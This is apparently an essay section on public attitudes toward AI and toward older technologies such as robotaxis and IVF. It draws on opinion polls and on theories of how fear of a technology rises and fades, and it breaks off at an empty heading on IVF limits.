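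Few studies have followed the same people for long enough to see whether any improvement in opinion lasts. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) tracked about 125 employees of an American state transportation department while it tried out AI tools. Of those who began as skeptics, 40 percent became cautiously positive. Of the enthusiasts, 68 percent became less positive, most of them also ending up cautiously positive. Some of this would have happened without any AI, because people who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again. But a year of using an office chatbot could plausibly moderate people's opinions by showing skeptics that it works and enthusiasts what it can't do.

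Another study suggests that people may come to need AI without growing fonder of it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on the study's scale, while their positive attitudes weakened from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative ones from 3.45 to 3.17. If that is typical, the public may never come to love AI, but even indifferent users may defend it, much as people would fight to keep their electricity supply without feeling warmly about it.

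### The case of robotaxis

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are a better test than chatbots of how direct experience affects opinion of AI, because they arrived in some cities and not others, and people who never ride in one still see them on the street. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest operator in San Francisco. It opened its service there to everyone in June 2024 (Waymo, 2024).

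Polls from before and after that date show a large change. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports San Francisco voters' support for allowing "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" to carry passengers on the city's roads. In September 2023, 44 percent supported this and 51 percent opposed it. In July 2025, in a poll of 802 voters, 67 percent supported it and 29 percent opposed it. Strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 percent. The most common reason supporters gave in their own words was that the cars drove more safely than people.

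The pollsters surveyed voters regardless of whether they had ridden in a robotaxi, so the change can't be explained by enthusiasts choosing to ride. Some voters must have changed their minds, unless the city's electorate turned over remarkably fast. But there are reasons to discount the 23-point change somewhat. GrowSF is a local political group that likes the cars, as the title of its companion article, *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), shows. GrowSF also says in the article that several well-known incidents, especially ones involving Waymo's rival Cruise, had added to earlier skepticism, so opinion may have been at a low point during the 2023 poll. Nobody asked the same questions in a similar city without robotaxis for comparison.

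A later poll by the San Francisco Chronicle, which had a different sponsor, supports the general picture. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that 42 percent of 1,077 registered voters called self-driving cars a good thing, while 18 percent reacted negatively. Another 39 percent had mixed feelings, which were hard to express in response to the GrowSF question. Even after years of seeing the cars, people remained divided along political lines. Self-described progressives opposed them by 30 to 25 percent, while moderates favored them by 54 to 10.

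*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71 percent of American adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among the few who had ridden in one, 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. This gap doesn't establish that riding made people more comfortable, because nervous people presumably avoid booking a ride. The comparison between chatbot users and non-users has the same weakness. Riders also differ from non-riders in education. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 and found that 18 percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3 percent of those with some college education.

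Comparing places has a similar problem. In a survey of more than 3,000 consumers described in Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, 52 percent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent of those elsewhere. But Waymo began in big cities, whose residents may have been more open to the idea anyway. In a July 2025 Marist Poll, 31 percent of people in big cities said they were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14 percent in suburbs and 3 percent in small towns. The change over time in San Francisco is better evidence than these differences between places.

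Batur and Pendyala also found something that matters more for politics. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation and to support public spending on it. Yet they were no less likely to think that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, or to want a way to take control of the car. About three quarters of all respondents agreed with each of the last two views.

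So riders came to trust the car, or had trusted it from the start, but still wanted somebody to oversee it. If people respond to AI more generally in the same way, the spread of benefits might end support for bans but barely change support for inspection and testing. This is in some tension with the British experiment, in which ChatGPT users became less keen on government limits. However, wanting limits on a technology is different from wanting a say in it, and the questions were about different products.

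### What people object to

San Franciscans could check the main worry about robotaxis by watching how the cars behaved at a crossing. Few of the complaints about AI in general can be checked that way. Most chatbot users already think the product works. About half of American adults use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 percent of all adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 percent thought they hurt it. In the same survey, though, 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and only 16 percent expected it to be good. The gap was much narrower when people judged the effect on their own lives, with 31 percent expecting it to be bad and 23 percent expecting it to be good.

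Jobs are the most common worry. In the Pew series, the share of adults who expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. When Gallup asked about a ten-year period, 79 percent expected fewer jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagined "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night along Interstate 35. A better chatbot wouldn't reassure him, because improvements in AI, if anything, make what he fears more likely.

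Electricity bills come close behind, and in at least one poll they came first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 29 percent of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. The order shouldn't be taken too seriously, because offering two answers about electricity makes it likely that many people will choose one of them. But other pollsters have found the same discontent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, based on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, only 14 percent expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs.

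Many Americans also distrust the companies that develop AI and the government that regulates it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Two thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Distrust of the government partly depends on who governs. Between 2024 and 2026, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, it rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

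These objections help to explain why using AI has done so little to improve its reputation. A person can find ChatGPT useful every day without learning whether a neighbor will lose a job to it, who will pay for the new power lines, or whether its makers are honest. Experience seems to change minds when it bears on what people were worried about. If so, the benefits that would weaken opposition are those that address the complaints directly, such as lower bills or secure work. A cure for a disease would be welcome, but it would not address Theusch's worry about his truck.

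Some people who expect good things from AI still want more regulation of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 65 percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83 percent among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, and 43 percent among the small group who expected it to be very positive.

Seventy-eight percent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 51 percent said in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that it was developing faster than they had expected. But AI has ranked low when pollsters have asked what people care about most, although its importance has been rising quickly.

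Voters find it harder to say which party would do better on AI than on other issues, which suggests they haven't yet tied it to their party loyalties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election to Trump, would have handled each of eight policy areas better or worse. On AI regulation, 24 percent said she would have done about the same, the highest share for any of the eight. The gap between the parties was still 65 points, so the issue is polarized, only less than others. But opinions that people hold lightly and haven't tied to a party should be easier to change, in either direction, than opinions about immigration.

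### Experts and other countries

People who work on AI think much better of it than the public does. In 2024 Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 published AI researchers. The researchers were far more optimistic, especially about medical care, the economy and education, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026). Loakman and Lin ran their own survey in 2025, comparing 76 academics and industry professionals with 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. The largest gap was 42 points, with 74 percent of the public strongly believing that AI can't be creative, compared with 32 percent of practitioners.

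On some questions, practitioners leaned the same way as the public, but less strongly. For example, 90 percent of the public and 64 percent of practitioners opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without the owners' explicit consent. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited people through university mailing lists, Reddit and personal contacts, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but their direction agrees with Pew's results.

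Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they also chose to spend their careers on it, and many earn good money from it. Their opinions are therefore an unreliable guide to what the public would think if it knew more. Comparisons between users and non-users have the same problem, though it is less extreme. Experts can also be optimistic about AI without believing it is safe, and many of the people who build it fear it could end in catastrophe.

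Differences between countries are a harder problem for the idea that people warm to AI once they feel its benefits. In the 2024 Ipsos poll, Chinese respondents were more than twice as likely as Americans to be excited about products that use AI. Chinese people almost certainly hadn't received more than twice as much benefit from AI by then, so their greater enthusiasm probably had another cause.

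Several things could explain the difference between Chinese and American opinion. Over the past few decades, Chinese people have seen new technology arrive together with rapidly rising incomes, and may reasonably expect the same again. Americans have more recent memories of social media and of factory towns that never recovered. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes, and online polls in China tend to reach wealthier, better-educated people in cities. Both of these would make the real difference smaller than the reported one. Trust in institutions could also matter, since Americans have little trust in AI companies or their government. But trust can't be the full explanation, because Swiss people generally trust their government and still grew colder toward AI.

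There is some evidence that the gap shrinks when people consider particular uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyzed a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The survey covered six military uses of AI, from giving advice to killing without human control. Support differed only moderately between countries, and the fully autonomous use of lethal force was the least popular in all nine.

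Views on military AI may not generalize, since fear of a hostile neighbor can lead people to support weapons they dislike. Even so, the result suggests that the Chinese and American publics may differ less over specific rules than in how excited they are about AI. For the early-backlash argument, the cautious reading is that American hostility may owe as much to American politics and companies as to AI, and isn't a stage every country passes through before the benefits arrive.

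### Opinion of AI that people have not met yet

Almost all the evidence above concerns fairly ordinary AI. Gallup found that Americans rated AI as worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice. Baumann and colleagues told their respondents to leave out "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. That was sensible for a study of loans and job interviews, but we can't infer from it how the Swiss would feel about a machine that did surpass them.

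Some people who worry about more capable AI put little weight on current polls. They argue that the public is judging chatbots, which act only when asked, and would see a system that pursued its own goals for months, better than any person could, as a different sort of thing. Opinion might then change within weeks, as it did about Covid in early 2020, when a few alarmed people persuaded others, who persuaded more. If this is right, nobody needs to hurry to use today's hostility, because a much stronger reaction may be coming. It is equally possible that such a system would first become known for something wonderful, and that opinion would shift suddenly toward enthusiasm.

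The argument is sound within its limits, but people's views of familiar AI probably influence their views of unfamiliar AI more than the argument implies. Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of support for military AI, which few civilians have dealt with, was whether a person thought AI in general was beneficial. People's first reaction to a far more capable system may similarly depend on what they think of the companies and products they know.

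Besides, some of today's hostility is already about the future. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so they were probably thinking of more than chatbots. Theusch, too, was talking about trucks he expects to see on the interstate. When more capable AI arrives, opinions like his may change less than opinions formed by using ChatGPT.

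## Why do attitudes to a new technology change?

Since at least the 1970s, researchers have tried to explain why people come to fear a technology and why they sometimes stop. Most studied older technologies, such as nuclear power, food preservatives and radio. Their explanations matter here because the early-backlash argument holds only if the spread of benefits causes hostility to fall. If hostility faded because people grew bored, or because a legislature had passed a law, the timing would have little to do with how many people AI had helped.

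### Dread and unfamiliarity

The public and experts have long disagreed about nuclear power. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. The students and League members could estimate deaths fairly well, but they considered more than deaths when judging risk.

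To find out what else people had in mind, Slovic and his colleagues asked them to rate hazards on a list of traits, then looked for traits whose ratings rose and fell together. Most of the traits fell into two clusters. *Dread* covers hazards that people can't control or avoid, that could kill many at once, and that put some people at risk for the benefit of others. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. *Honors 101*, a set of Sacramento State course notes on this work, gives nuclear power as an example of a dreaded risk and genetically engineered food as an example of an unknown one. X-rays, by contrast, arouse little dread, and the risk from bees is well understood.

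Dread has more to do with politics. Slovic found that the more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted strict regulation of it.

As AI spreads, it will stop being new and its effects will become easier to see, so it should seem less unknown. But people can benefit from AI without dreading it less. Someone who finds a chatbot useful has no more control over an AI laboratory than before, and may still fear that a very capable system might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Slovic's work therefore suggests that people will relax about everyday AI while still wanting rules for the most powerful systems. Riders of driverless cars fit this pattern, since they trusted the cars more than other people did but were just as keen to have a say.

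Slovic also thought that people read accidents as signals of how risky a technology is. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it cost the industry enormously because people took it as evidence that the experts didn't have the technology under control. A single AI accident might likewise undo the effect of years of growing familiarity. All of this is inference, though, because Slovic compared different hazards at about the same time rather than following one as people got used to it.

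### How news of a benefit can reduce fear

The best support for the claim that benefits reduce fear comes from an experiment on how people judge risk. Dangerous technologies are usually useful, because few people would tolerate one that was both dangerous and useless. Yet the riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to rate it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people use their general feeling about a thing, its "affect", as a mental shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. A person who feels good about vaccines will call them useful and safe without weighing the two questions separately.

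If that is right, people should rely on the shortcut more when they have no time to think. The researchers asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For a typical item, the correlation between the students' risk ratings and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. (At −1, the two ratings would move in perfect opposition, and at 0 they would be unrelated.)

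The second study tested whether changing one judgment would change the other. It went as follows:

1. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales.
2. The researchers divided them at random into four groups. Each group read a short passage about each technology, arguing that its risk was high, that its risk was low, that its benefit was high or that its benefit was low. A passage about risk left out benefits, and the other way round.
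3. The students rated everything again.

Reading a passage on the low risk of nuclear power reduced students' average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage gave no information about benefits. More importantly, students who read about the high benefits of nuclear power, such as that it could supply almost unlimited electricity without imported oil, then rated it as less risky. The same happened with natural gas and food preservatives.

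These averages include many people who didn't react. A passage changed the rating it was meant to change in only 50 percent of 657 attempts. In 45 percent of those successes, the other rating also moved as the researchers had predicted. So in less than a quarter of attempts did news of a benefit also reduce fear, or reassurance also raise people's opinion of the benefits.

The finding has held up fairly well. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Passages about high benefits lowered perceived risk by an average of 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. Passages about high risks lowered perceived benefits by 1.01 points, so bad news seems to have had a larger effect than good news. Telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues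 point out that neither experiment proves that feelings are responsible. People might infer one rating from the other, or simply take "risky" to mean "bad".

The affect heuristic predicts that a new kidney drug developed with AI could make people less afraid that AI will escape human control, even though the drug has no bearing on that danger. People who think the danger is real therefore have a reason to seek rules before the drug arrives. But the heuristic is also a reason to doubt today's hostility, because someone who dislikes AI for its effect on art or electricity bills may also overrate its other dangers and underrate its medical promise. Widespread fear now is therefore no better evidence that AI is dangerous than widespread affection later would be that it is safe.

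The experiments also don't show how attitudes change when people live with a technology rather than read about it. Participants gave their second ratings soon after reading a paragraph, so we don't know whether the effect would last a week. They rated risk but weren't asked whether they wanted fewer rules. People may also keep their feelings about a product separate from their feelings about the technology, as many chatbot users seem to do.

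The passage about nuclear power's low risk also attributed the industry's safety record partly to heavy federal monitoring, with government inspectors at every plant. Some readers may have warmed to nuclear power because they learned it was closely regulated. In 2026, the training of AI models in the United States has no comparable federal monitoring.

### Why knowing more may not help

Many people assume the public will accept a technology once it knows more about it. Researchers studying attitudes to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, call this the familiarity hypothesis. It came from polls in which few people claimed to know much about nanotechnology, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks.

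Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,862 people in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They gave some participants the same balanced information about risks and benefits, gave others none, and compared the reactions of people with different values. The information divided people by their values rather than making them more favorable overall. Compared with similar participants who got no information, those with individualistic and hierarchical values, who roughly favor free markets and established authority, were more inclined to see benefits after reading it, while those with egalitarian and communitarian values were more inclined to see risks.

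Polls had linked knowledge of nanotechnology with approval of it, but Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, concluded that familiarity did not cause the favorable views. Individualistic people were more likely both to learn about nanotechnology and to approve of it. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't can mislead in the same way.

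If AI follows this pattern, news of its discoveries will divide the public. One reader might see an AI-designed drug as proof of what private companies can achieve, and another might ask who owns the patent. Average opinion could stay the same while the two sides move further apart. That would make it harder to pass a law that needs votes from both parties, so the opportunity for a backlash could end even if the public is as hostile as before.

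However, Kahan's participants had only read a paragraph about nanotechnology, and a patient who recovers thanks to a drug has much stronger evidence than that. In San Francisco, support for robotaxis rose a great deal while people still disagreed along political lines, which suggests that experience can change attitudes without ending political divisions.

Kahan's experiment and Slovic's work are both reasons to doubt that people distrust AI because they don't understand it. Slovic found that experts and the public often disagree because they care about different things, so citing accident rates doesn't answer a complaint about who is in control or who bears the risk. General ignorance of science also can't easily explain why people accept some of it and reject the rest. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) notes that people in wealthy democracies express quite high trust in research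 as a whole, while "pockets" of them refuse to follow particular scientific advice.

The polls on AI point the same way, since young Americans use it more than their elders and have grown more worried about it. Ignorance probably does matter for some beliefs, such as that AI is useless, and in Switzerland it was less educated people who became more critical after ChatGPT's release. Teaching people about AI can correct their mistakes, but it won't lower the electricity bill of someone who lives near a data center or settle whether people should trust the companies that build AI.

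### Who gains and who loses

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Harvard professor of international development, looked for the causes of resistance to new technologies in nearly 600 years of history. His nine cases range from coffee and the printing press to genetically modified salmon. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the book, conflict over a technology intensifies when people think a small part of society will get the benefits while the risks are spread more widely. Juma expected such conflicts to be worse in countries with great economic and political inequality.

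People don't always state their objections in these terms. Juma wrote that challenges to a new technology are "often clothed in other concerns", as quoted in *Change's Challengers*, Alex Trembath's 2017 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. When margarine reached the United States, for example, the dairy industry organized to fight it. The authorities objected to coffee, which people from every social class met in public to drink and talk over.

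An invented example shows why this account predicts lasting hostility if the gains stay concentrated. Suppose AI makes 10 people in a town of 100 richer by $12,000 a year each, while the other 90 each pay $200 a year more for electricity. The town gains $102,000 a year, or about $1,000 per person, but 90 percent of its residents are worse off. If AI then becomes twice as productive, and both the gains and the electricity costs double, the average gain rises to about $2,000, but those 90 residents now lose $400 each. They have more reason to oppose AI even though its total benefits have grown.

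If Juma is right, waiting doesn't weaken a backlash unless somebody shares out the gains, for example by taxing AI companies.

This account is hard to apply to AI because many people already benefit from chatbots without paying for them, while a small number of companies earn most of the money and make most of the decisions. People could therefore grow friendlier to AI if they judge it by what it does for them, but they would have no reason to if they judge it by who profits.

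Juma's evidence is broad but hard to test. Case histories don't show how much hostility would fall if the gains were shared more evenly, and Juma chose which cases to include. The idea that economic worries lie behind other objections is also hard to disprove, because a critic can attribute such worries to almost anyone. A parent who says she fears what chatbots do to children may mean exactly that. Trembath draws a more generous conclusion from the book, that some resistance may be necessary when an innovation benefits a few people at the expense of many, and that skeptics have a stronger case when nobody consulted them.

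### Boredom, thermostats and panics

Public attention to a problem can fade even if nobody has solved it. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that a solution is near. In the third stage they realize that a solution would be costly, partly because millions of people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Next they become discouraged or bored, and their attention shifts to another issue. The last stage is a long period in which the problem regains public attention only now and then.

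The third stage resembles the second premise of the early-backlash argument. Downs gave the example of smog, which cars helped to cause. People who wanted cleaner air also wanted to drive. If AI becomes as useful as the car, voters may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that strict limits would require, even if they dislike its effects on jobs or privacy as much as before.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people don't suffer from it directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and it isn't exciting in itself. So far AI probably meets the first condition and certainly meets the second, but it fails the third because new models and incidents keep it in the news. If AI caused mass unemployment, it would no longer meet the first condition either. Downs estimated that less than 15 percent of the population suffers from a typical problem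 of this sort, and if AI put a larger share out of work, the public would be unlikely to lose interest.

Downs also observed that agencies and programs created at the height of public concern usually outlast it. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes early restraints will last, but his own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, did not. In 1975, Congress replaced the office, which had run much of President Lyndon Johnson's "War on Poverty". Head Start, a preschool program the office had launched, outlived it by decades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) supports Downs on timing. It found that the US government was busiest creating and reorganizing its agencies during the peak of public concern about an issue or just afterward. On this account, public attention is a better reason to act early than the hope that restraints will last.

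Demand for rules can also fall because the government has met it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. If *P\** is the amount of policy that people want and *P* is the amount they have, their demand for more is

*R* = *P\** − *P*

Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 7 on a ten-point scale, but the current rules are at 2. Their demand for stricter rules is the difference, 5. A new law that raised strictness to 6 would cut that demand to 1, even though nobody had come to like AI more.

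Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending between 1977 and 1991. He took the percentage of people who thought the country was spending too little on something and subtracted the percentage who thought it was spending too much. When Congress increased the defense budget by 1 percent, this measure fell by 2.7 points, after allowing for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. For social programs taken together, it fell by only 0.18 points. He found no reliable response for foreign aid, space exploration or crime, probably because people knew less about those budgets.

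The thermostat model therefore predicts that the backlash against AI will weaken after it wins some rules. This need not harm its supporters, because if a later government repealed the rules, *P* would drop and the demand for rules would return. But people might relax too soon. In Wlezien's study, the public reacted when Congress decided to spend money and showed no separate reaction when the money was spent. If AI is similar, a well-publicized but weak law could satisfy voters almost as well as a strong one, which would make lip service a good strategy for the industry.

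It is uncertain whether AI policy would produce this response. Budgets come out every year and are easy to compare, while few people could tell whether AI rules had become stricter since last year. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, also applies the thermostat only to issues that divide the parties. It argues that opinion on nonpartisan issues behaves differently, and that issues tied to changing social values follow long-term trends. Americans haven't yet divided over AI as sharply as they have over most issues.

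Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies digital technology and young people, argues that worry about a technology can fade without anyone showing it was mistaken. In 1941 an American pediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Hardly anyone worries about radio now, and in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) suggests that many parents would be delighted if their children swapped their phones for it. She describes a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed, politicians win credit for responding and ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to build on. In her account, research did not calm the earlier fears, because people began worrying about a newer technology before the scientists had finished.

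This should make AI's opponents cautious about laws that politicians pass during a panic. In the 1950s, a psychiatrist's attack on comic books helped bring about restrictive laws, and teenage aggression remained a problem. But Orben mostly discusses media that children use at home. A similar history of asbestos or leaded gasoline would make early alarm look much wiser.

Some people expect alarm about AI to fade as alarm about radio did. An article from the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that generally favors biotechnology, predicts that panic over generative AI will subside as people get used to it and the media lose interest. American concern has stayed roughly level since 2023, so this hasn't happened yet. Orben's cycle is also hard to apply to AI. People stopped worrying about radio when television came along, but the next alarming technology after chatbots may well be a more capable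 kind of AI, in which case people would still be worried about AI.

Several of these accounts could be true at once, and a decline in the polls would not be enough to tell them apart. If demand for regulation dropped just after a new law, that would suggest the thermostat account. If people who had gained nothing from AI became friendlier to it as quickly as those who had gained a lot, its benefits would be an unlikely cause.

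| Account | Why attitudes change | Prediction for AI as its benefits spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity | People get used to a new risk but still dread catastrophe | They relax about everyday AI and still want rules for the most powerful systems |
| Affect heuristic | Good news about benefits makes a technology feel safer | Fear falls, even of dangers that remain |
| Values | People read the same information differently | Opinion divides |
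| Distribution | People respond to who gains and who loses | Hostility lasts if the gains stay concentrated |
| Issue attention | People get bored or find the solution too costly | Pressure for limits fades, even if people like AI no better |
| Thermostat | New rules satisfy the demand for rules | Demand stays high until governments act |
| Technology panics | Worry moves to something newer | Worry moves on, perhaps to newer AI |

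## When has hostility faded once a technology proved useful?

According to the early-backlash argument, people stop opposing a technology as its benefits spread, or at least lose the power to restrict it. AI's benefits have barely begun to spread, so older technologies offer a better test. People often cite in vitro fertilization (IVF) as a case of fear turning into approval, but the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Recombinant DNA and the motor car also overcame early resistance. Public opinion of social media, by contrast, worsened after most people had signed up.

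### In vitro fertilization

In IVF, doctors take eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilize them with sperm in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in her uterus. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham, England, on July 25, 1978, after about a decade of work by the biologist Robert Edwards and the gynecologist Patrick Steptoe.

Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, by the science writer Ronald Bailey, describes the public's reaction to IVF as "initial fear and loathing followed by a warm embrace". Bailey cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", and a Gallup poll taken soon after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in which 60 percent approved of IVF. Chertman, in *The Pursuit of Parenthood*, also recalls when bioethicists, newspapers and even the Nobel laureate James Watson denounced the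 technique.

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group wary of human genetic engineering, says people who tell the story this way are trying to "rewrite the history". It argues that the public reacted to Brown's birth with fascination and approval, and that commentators describe a turnaround to suggest people will also get used to cloning and "designer babies". Neither side is neutral, since Bailey expects the public to accept human clones and genetic enhancement eventually and the Center doesn't want it to.

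The 1969 poll is weak evidence. Weber, reviewing Robin Marantz Henig's book *Pandora's Baby*, quotes her as reporting that more than half of adults thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were against God's will and would "encourage promiscuity". Neither Weber nor Bailey gives the question or an exact percentage. If the pollsters asked about the three practices together, someone who objected only to surrogacy might have been counted as an opponent of IVF. Weber adds that the "same poll" in 1978 found 60 percent in favor of making IVF available to anyone who wanted it. But that figure matches Gallup's, and Gallup asked a much narrower question.

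Gallup's interviewers described how a doctor had fertilized a woman's egg with her husband's sperm. They asked whether respondents' views were closer to those of people who opposed this as "not natural" or those of people who favored it because it let a couple have a child when otherwise they couldn't. Opposition was 27 percent in Gallup's original report and 28 percent in Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (2003). The polling firm Louis Harris and Associates interviewed 1,501 American women at almost exactly the same time. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), prepared for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), reprinted both sets of results.

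| View of IVF, August 4–7, 1978 | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Favor the operation (Gallup, all adults) | 60% |
| Would undergo it if they wanted a child and couldn't have one (Gallup, all adults) | 53% |
| Approve of the procedure (Harris, women) | 52% |
| It should be available to married couples who can't otherwise have children (Harris, women) | 85% |
| It should be available to unmarried couples who live together and can't have children (Harris, women) | 21% |
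| Doctors shouldn't use it until further tests show its effect on birth defects (Harris, women) | 63% |
| Favor federal money for the research (Harris, women) | 42% |

Polls from that weekend could have been used to show either that Americans welcomed IVF or that they were alarmed by it. The answers differ so much that a change in question wording could explain the whole apparent shift since 1969. Politicians later chose poll results that suited them when debating embryo research. The New Atlantis reports that in a 2006 debate, one senator said 72 percent of Americans supported stem cell research and another said a large majority opposed all human cloning, and both could have been right.

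Most Americans may have had no settled view of IVF before 1978. *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a Congressional Research Service report to a House subcommittee, covered IVF and noted that the loudest criticism was coming from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and not yet "in a concerted fashion from the general public". The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that concern had stayed within small, knowledgeable elites until the news of Brown's impending birth. If so, the public first thought seriously about IVF when there was already a healthy baby, and it neither overcame a deep revulsion nor approved from the start.

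Brown's birth had benefited only one family, so widespread benefits can't explain the approval that Gallup found days later. The birth did address a specific fear, because doctors had disagreed about whether IVF could produce a normal baby. But one healthy girl was weak evidence about the risk of birth defects, and most women in the Harris poll, though they wanted IVF to be available, still wanted doctors to wait for more tests.

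Press coverage may have mattered as much as Louise Brown's birth in making IVF acceptable. Dow (2018), in *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'*, examined more than 140 articles from British national newspapers. The *Daily Mail*, which had bought exclusive rights to the story, presented Brown's parents as a shy, home-loving woman and her devoted husband, a railway truck driver. Dow argues that such coverage made IVF look like simple help for married couples and pushed aside harder questions about embryos. The study didn't examine readers, so it can't show how many minds the coverage changed. But Dow's account is a reasonable alternative to the idea that usefulness alone won people over.

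Australia has better evidence, because pollsters there asked the same question in 14 surveys. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports that 77 percent of Australians approved of IVF for infertile married couples in 1981 and 86 percent did in 2001. Approval fell by 8 points in the first year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos. It averaged about 75 percent in polls from July 1982 to January 1997 and about 86 percent in 2000 and 2001. By then, nearly 2 percent of Australian babies were conceived by IVF.

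The early-backlash argument would predict this change, but the change is modest and began from a very high level. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the growing number of births and frequent media discussion may both have helped, but their data can't separate the two effects.

Australians' approval of IVF also spread unevenly to other uses of reproductive technology. The share who would let single women use donor sperm rose from 18 percent in 1993 to 38 percent in 2000. Support for commercial surrogacy in 1993 was no higher than support for surrogacy in general had been in 1982. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* reports that strong disapproval of using IVF to choose a child's sex rose from 31 percent in 2007 to 40 percent in 2016.

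In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, based on a May 2024 poll, 82 percent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable. That figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 60 percent who favored IVF in 1978, because people can think a practice acceptable without favoring it. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* makes a similar mistake when it treats the 28 percent who opposed IVF in 1978 and the 12 percent who called it morally wrong in 2013 as a decline. Answers depend heavily on the question's wording. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), only about 6 in 10 adults favored protecting access, and nearly half of independents took neither side. Gallup also found that just 49 percent thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos, which clinics commonly do.

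### What happened to the limits on IVF

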